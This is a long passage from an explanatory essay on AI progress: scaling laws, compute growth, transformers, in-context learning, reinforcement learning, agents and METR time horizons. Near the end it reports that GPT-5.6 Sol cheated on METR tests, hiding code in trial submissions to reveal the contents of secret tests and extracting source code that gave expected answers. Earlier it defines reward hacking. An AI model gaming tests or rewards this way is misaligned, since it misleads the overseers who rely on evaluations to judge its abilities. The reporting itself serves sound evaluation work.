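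Reporting these figures to three decimal places overstates their certainty. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B's estimated value. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their conclusions.

### Predicted loss is not predicted ability

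A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next token. It doesn't predict whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or plan a journey. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every section of the Pile, a large collection of test documents, yet it did worse in four MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Small changes in loss can also go with large changes in ability. The equation puts the two models only 0.026 apart, but their average MMLU scores differ by 7.6 percentage points. (Chinchilla also had a slightly different training method and mix of text.)

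Researchers can also plot benchmark scores against compute, but these curves are less dependable. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it fairly tractable to forecast how much compute will exist but hard to predict what abilities it will bring. Researchers therefore can't use a scaling law to calculate the amount of compute at which a model becomes AGI.

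### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2010 a small vision network at the University of Montreal took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a trillion times as much.

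Most of the growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute. Developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018.

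No public figures exist for the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, and figures for earlier models are often guesses. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on comments that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true number could be three times higher or lower. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative". Continuing the trend from Grok 4 would put the largest training run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but nobody outside the laboratories can check this.

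The trend is not a reliable guide to any particular model. Earlier GPT releases suggested that GPT-5 would use about 10^27 FLOP, but it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The same article reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods.

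### How much came from better methods

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures improvements in algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. For example, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, according to an OpenAI study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

For language models, estimates of the yearly gain run from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things:

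- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked at how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and got a sixfold gain, with a range from 1 to 50.
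- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the cheapest model to reach each score between 2023 and 2025. The median gain was 16-fold, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold.

MIRI's figures describe how quickly followers can catch up, which may be much easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can train a small model on a large model's answers, a shortcut called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The article's guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year overall, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times.

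The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can be used to estimate roughly how much progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a fixed method, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit of ln(C). Fivefold annual growth in compute would therefore add 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units a year, or about half the total. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year, but their range is 0.1 to 0.5, so compute could account for most of the progress or very little of it. For text prediction between 2012 and 2023, the 2024 study found that added compute contributed more than better algorithms.

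This division is valid only if compute and methods contribute separately, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt that they do. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most of the inventions each cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they saved less than the individual results implied. The big exception was the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the amount of compute. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

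Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's proportions explain 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If so, much of the seemingly steady invention was the use of two inventions at ever larger scale, and the gains would have been far smaller without bigger clusters. But they ran no experiment above about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more compute. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Epoch AI adds that better training data probably explains a large share, because models kept improving in the year before its article without much growth in training compute.

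### Power, memory and money

The largest AI data centres in 2026 draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest known. Its computing capacity equals that of 1.5 million H100s, which could in principle repeat GPT-3's training in about nine minutes. Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. That is well short of fivefold yearly growth, although a developer can also spread one training run over several sites.

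Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it. By early 2026, demand from data centres had also pushed up the price of memory for phones and laptops.

Cost may matter more than either. If spending on a leading training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a developer that spends $1 billion on a run today would spend $43 billion on one in three years. Making runs longer helps only up to a point, because eventually a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks this limit could slow the growth of training compute after 2027.

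The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute. The leading laboratories have outpaced it by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. At that limit, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry can build. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and expects that speeding up the build-out enough to sustain scaling would take dramatic economic changes.

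## Why did training on broad data produce one model with many skills?

Training on broad data gave language models many skills because predicting varied text requires them, including grammar, chemistry and arithmetic. A model reduces its prediction errors by improving at all of them.

Until about 2018, developers usually built a separate model for each task. A company that wanted to sort customer reviews, translate them and answer questions about them would collect three labelled datasets and train three models. Developers now start with *pretraining*, which means training a model on a broad dataset, and then adapt the model to particular tasks. Pretraining is *self-supervised*, because the right answers come from the data itself. Researchers use the term *foundation model* for a model that serves as a base for many tasks.

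### Predicting the next token

Take the sentence "Maria left her umbrella at home, so she got wet", and treat each word as one token. Training on it works like this:

1. The model receives "Maria" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Thousands of words could follow, so even a good model might give "left" only 1%.
2. The model makes the same kind of prediction after "Maria left", after "Maria left her", and so on. The ten words provide nine predictions.
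3. Suppose the model gives "wet" a probability of 60% at the end. Its loss for that word is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. At 5%, the loss would have been 3.00.
4. The training program averages the losses and adjusts the parameters to reduce them.

These predictions depend on different kinds of knowledge. Grammar makes a verb likely after "so she". A model can prefer "wet" to "dry" by knowing that umbrellas keep off rain and inferring that it was raining, which the sentence never states. It could also get this right just because "umbrella" and "wet" often occur together. Such shortcuts fail more often across trillions of tokens, so training favours parameters that capture something more general. Dhar cites a conjecture by the researcher Samuel Bowman that predicting text happened to be a task of just the right difficulty for this.

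### How the transformer connects words

In the example, the word "umbrella" comes six words before "wet". Older language networks passed information along one word at a time, which made distant connections hard to learn. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which connects every pair of words directly through a calculation called *attention*.

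A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. It adds a pattern of numbers for the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same to it. From each token's list, it then calculates three more lists, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*, using parameters set in training. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is a score for how much the second token matters to the first. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%, and the result is the weighted average of the tokens' values:

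Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Dhar illustrates the need for this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was tired." Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wet", "it" would mean the road. Suppose that at "tired" the score is 3 for "chicken" and 1 for "road", and ignore the other words. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 20.1 and 2.7, then divides each result by their sum to get weights of 88% and 12%. The updated list for "tired" contains mostly information from "chicken". Training sets the parameters that produce the scores, so nobody writes a rule about chickens and roads.

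Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in *attention heads* with different parameters, so one head can link pronouns to nouns while another tracks the previous word. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Models that predict text give later tokens a weight of zero, because otherwise they could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

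None of these steps requires the tokens to be words, so a transformer can handle anything that developers can write as a sequence of number lists. It also processes every position of a training text at once, which suits GPUs. But the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a passage of 1,000 tokens has a million scores per head, and one of 10,000 tokens has 100 million.

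The transformer did not make AI general by itself, because a model trained only on pairs of translated sentences can only translate. Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation and trained it on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, among other data. It beat the previous best systems after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

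OpenAI's first GPT model combined the transformer with pretraining in 2018. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits it with showing that one general language model could adapt to many tasks with few labelled examples. Adapting it required *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of the new task. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fine-tuning typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. This produced a specialised copy of the model, which might have learned quirks of its small dataset instead of the task.

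GPT-3 made this step optional in 2020. OpenAI's researchers tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing its parameters. They described each task in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. *Zero-shot* prompts had an instruction but no examples. (Other studies use the term for any task, object or place missing from the training data.) *One-shot* prompts added one worked example, and *few-shot* prompts added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. GPT-3 then continued the text as it would any other. Performing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt is called *in-context learning*.

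One test gave GPT-3 words with random characters between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Text like this is unlikely to be common on the web, so the researchers took the improvement as a sign that GPT-3 was learning the task from the prompt, though they couldn't rule out that it had seen something similar in training. GPT-3 also answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA without looking anything up, and scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% in the three settings. The best fine-tuned model that answered the same way had scored 60.5%.

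Model size made a large difference. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10%. GPT-3 had not just memorised the sums, because only 17 of the 2,000 test problems were in its training data. But it could hardly ever reverse the letters of a word, and it did no better than guessing at whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

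AlexNet needed new photographs and another training run for each new category, but a GPT-3 user could set a new task by typing a few lines. Those lines didn't change the model's parameters, so nothing it learned from them carried over to the next prompt.

This is now so routine that users of AI assistants rarely think of it as learning. Examples matter less now that developers also train models on tasks phrased as instructions. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none, on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. The examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by only 1% to 3%, but often improved those of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, by more than 10%. On mathematics problems, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models did about as well with a plain instruction as with worked examples.

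### Turning images, sound and movement into tokens

To give a transformer a picture, developers cut it into small squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and put them in reading order. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 such squares. A small network turns each square into a list of numbers of the same length as the list for a word, and the transformer then treats squares and words the same way. Sound works similarly, with short stretches of a recording in place of squares. *OmniGAIA* (2026) describes this kind of shared token space as the common approach for models that handle text, vision and audio. One such model, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), accepts up to 256,000 tokens of text, images, video and sound at a time.

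Reading pictures this way is easier than producing them. A model writes text by choosing from a fixed vocabulary, but a square of pixels can take a practically unlimited number of forms. *LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, solves this with a *codebook*, a fixed list of typical patterns. Its software replaces each part of a picture with the closest entry, then uses further codebooks to describe what the earlier ones missed. To take an example with single numbers, the first codebook might contain 0, 5 and 10, and the second 0, 1, 2 and 3. The number 7.2 would become 5, leaving 2.2, which would become 2. The remaining 0.2 would be lost.

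Once text, images and speech are all converted to tokens from a codebook, one model can predict the next token of any of them by the same method. LongCat-Next uses 12.5 tokens for each second of sound, or 45,000 for an hour. Meituan's team reports that the model matches specialised vision models despite the detail lost in conversion. They also say most systems still treat images and sound as attachments to a language model.

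### Gato

DeepMind ran an early test of how many kinds of task one model could learn from data in a shared token space. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato also learned to write captions and hold simple conversations.

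Gato's text tokens were numbered from 0 to 31,999. The software scaled readings such as the angle of a robot's joint to between −1 and 1, then sorted them into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 up. A scaled reading of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. To control a robot or a game, Gato predicted the next action token, and the software turned it into a movement or a button press. The software then added the new camera image or game screen to the sequence.

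Gato passed the halfway point between random behaviour and an expert system built for the task on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. But the specialised programs that had produced its Atari training data still outperformed it, and a version trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44 games. Gato may have been too small to master everything at once, since DeepMind limited it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time. It could also take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which is very few given that a single image uses dozens.

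A more basic limit is that Gato learned by imitating recorded expert behaviour, and these scores come from tasks in its training data. They show that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but not that it can learn a new one from a prompt. Reed and colleagues expected that Gato could learn new tasks with further training on a small amount of data.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs became more general in a different sense, in that each needed less built-in knowledge than the last. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero did not use the fact that a Go position is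 equivalent when rotated, yet *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero still relied on a game's rules to work out where each move would lead. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so it could also play Atari games without being given their rules.

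The method was general, but each system it produced could do only one task. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go or explain a move in words. Researchers later used MuZero to control video compression, but that took another training run. A network trained only on chess games learns only chess, however good the learning method is. GPT-3's method was no more general than MuZero's, but its training data was text in which people wrote about nearly everything.

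### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that even if training on more data with more computing power keeps adding skills, it is often impossible to predict which ones will come next. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Another of their examples is the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 failed to beat chance. OpenAI had suspected that the model's design was at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training compute.

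Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
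|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model from the top row has a 91% chance of getting every answer wrong, which would make the ability look absent.

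Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth progress, and with more test questions even the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer.

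Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that small models already assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed at chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, and that the jumps they tested disappeared when they scored the probability a model gave to each option.

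Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who found tasks on which models improved only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that luck plays a part. The researchers reset the last layers of a small language model to random numbers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news and exam questions. The copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured loss instead of right answers. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

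On this account, the chance that a training run picks up the skill rises smoothly with model size. Since developers usually train one model of each size, they see a sudden jump when a run first succeeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced such jumps in small models to several attention heads learning which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying only those attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the jump recovered most of the ability. But these models had at most 410 million parameters, so the finding may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

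Schaeffer's argument is strong for arithmetic and similar tests, but sudden change still matters. Often a result is useful only if all of it is right, as with a computer program that fails because of one wrong line. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right succeeds about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right succeeds about 90% of the time. AI could therefore become useful for long jobs quite suddenly, even if its error rate had been falling steadily for years.

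Forecasters could predict that kind of change by tracking the error rate per step. Jumps that depend on luck are harder to predict, because estimating the odds takes many training runs, and training a frontier model 80 times would be too expensive. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a partial solution that works only for abilities someone has already thought to test. Researchers fine-tune small models on a task to make the ability appear earlier, then use the results to estimate when larger models will gain it without fine-tuning.

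## What did reinforcement learning and tool use add?

Reinforcement learning made language models much better at problems whose answers software can check, and tools let them work through long tasks instead of only writing a reply. Both gains are clearest in mathematics and programming, and are smaller and harder to measure in work that depends on judgement.

Pretraining rewards a model such as GPT-3 for predicting how a text will continue, whether or not the continuation is true or useful to the user. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", the model might continue with "What is the capital of Canada?", because quizzes contain lists of questions. It might also answer "Sydney", because people often make that mistake in writing.

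In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and a training program adjusts it to favor the ones that score well. For a language model, each action is choosing a token, and the score, or *reward*, usually comes once the answer is complete.

In the first widely used version, the method behind ChatGPT, human raters compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. Since people can't rate millions of answers, developers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices, and then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This taught models to follow instructions. But raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a clumsily written correct one, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called *reward hacking*.

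### Training on answers that software can check

Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable score. Software can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run a program to see whether it passes a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents this kind of training in unusual detail. DeepSeek's researchers started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any human examples of how to reason. Each round had four steps:

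1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question. They differed because the software picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the right places.
3. The program compared each reward with the average for the group.
4. It then raised the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowered the probability of those in below-average ones. Two limits kept the changes small, a cap on each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model.

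The comparison in step 3 produces the *relative advantage* of each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose the question is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the group has only four answers, one of which is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

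| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need questions that the model sometimes, but not always, gets right.

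DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the model generated about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average for human competitors.

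R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and it was poor at writing and open-ended questions. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added several more stages of training. These stages used a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), about 800,000 further examples that mixed the model's own best answers with non-reasoning material. A reward for sticking to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate.

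### Longer reasoning

R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, although the training didn't reward length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, both answer length and accuracy jumped.

Longer answers help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. To answer 47 × 36 at once, it has to do the whole multiplication within those layers. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it can read both results back and only has to add them to get 1,692. Writing out the steps can also help the model detect a mistake. It helps much less when the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning, such as the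 date of an obscure battle.

Longer answers take more computation and time. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP for a 200-token answer and at least 100 times as much for one of 20,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the short answer takes four seconds and the long one almost seven minutes. Generating 16 answers and taking the most common one multiplies the computation by another 16, and it raised R1-Zero's score by 8.8 percentage points.

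### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The pretrained model behind R1-Zero already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems on a single try, which supports the second view. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the training made some solutions the models could already reach more likely and others less likely.

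A group at Nvidia replied the same year that the training runs in such studies were too short. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model never solved, even after many attempts.

The advantage formula explains why both results are possible. Training can't reinforce a solution that never appears, and if the model finds one in only one of every 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of including it. But once the model is reliable at the easier steps, a solution that combines them may become common enough to appear and earn a reward. A long run could therefore reach solutions that the pretrained model would practically never have written. Whether training produces new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely matters little to someone who needs the first attempt to be right. It matters more for AGI, because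 a method that only improves the reliability of what the model learned in pretraining would be limited by the pretraining data.

### From a model to an agent

An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and the results of its earlier actions. The model only produces tokens, and the software around it, called a *harness*, turns some of them into actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that crashes. The model writes a command to open the relevant file, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes a correction and a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message, and the model tries again. This continues until the tests pass, the model marks the job as finished, or time runs out.

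Tools make up for some of a model's weaknesses. A calculator is more accurate than a model's own arithmetic, and a search engine can find facts newer than the model's training data. Long jobs produce more text than a model can process at once, so many agents keep notes in files, such as a list of what they have tried, and read them later. Like examples in a prompt, these notes don't change the model's parameters, so an agent without them starts the next job with no information from the last one.

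Feedback matters because even rare errors can ruin a long job, and an agent that runs a test can find and fix a mistake. The research organisation METR observed in its 2025 summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill for any single step.

Better harnesses make it difficult to say how much the models themselves have improved. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses rather than from larger models. This is a good objection to crediting scale alone, but it gives less reason to doubt the progress itself, because people use the model and its tools together.

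### METR's time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of the length of tasks an agent can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's own working time may be far less.

METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the range, from 66 single-step tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts get eight hours. METR then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that turns the human time into a probability of success:

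P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which its probability of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives 80%.

For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, METR's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 4 hours. If the horizons were exactly 16 and 4 hours, b would be 1, meaning that doubling a task's length would halve the odds of success. The model would then complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. Requiring 99% success would cut the horizon from 16 hours to about ten minutes, though this estimate assumes the curve keeps its shape far from the middle.

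| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours; no reliable value |

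Most of these values come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Opus 4.5 figure is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the last two are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The ranges for the two Opus models are 95% confidence intervals.

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The table also shows growth speeding up, with the horizon doubling about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, since o1 was OpenAI's first. But the three-and-a-half-month figure depends heavily on Opus 4.6, whose true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

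That uncertainty arises because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR already described the new set as "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

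Training that rewards passing a test can also reward finding a way around it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR trusts neither number.

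*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The difficulty of the longest new tasks is based on estimates of how long people would need to complete them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

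### How far the skills carry over

METR's main results come from tasks that software can score, and much of the models' training uses such tasks too. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks also involved no other agents and rarely included resource limits or penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that goals at work often change partway through a job, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. A long time horizon in METR's tests therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over a two-day office assignment.

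Some of the best evidence on real work comes from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Code can be tested automatically, so the lack of a clear score can't fully explain the gap. Large existing systems and unclear requests probably matter too.

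Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons projected from a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the projections would be about three to four times as long as Naam's figures.

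Still, the real-world results are improving. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If longer tasks are generally harder, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues that progress at the stricter 80% standard has been much slower than forecasts implied. The OpenAI figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, from better harnesses, or from researchers learning which jobs to hand over.

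Results are similarly mixed for work without a clear score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers graded the designs. A year earlier the designs had been "clearly below the bar", while those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so the bar was apparently not very high. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

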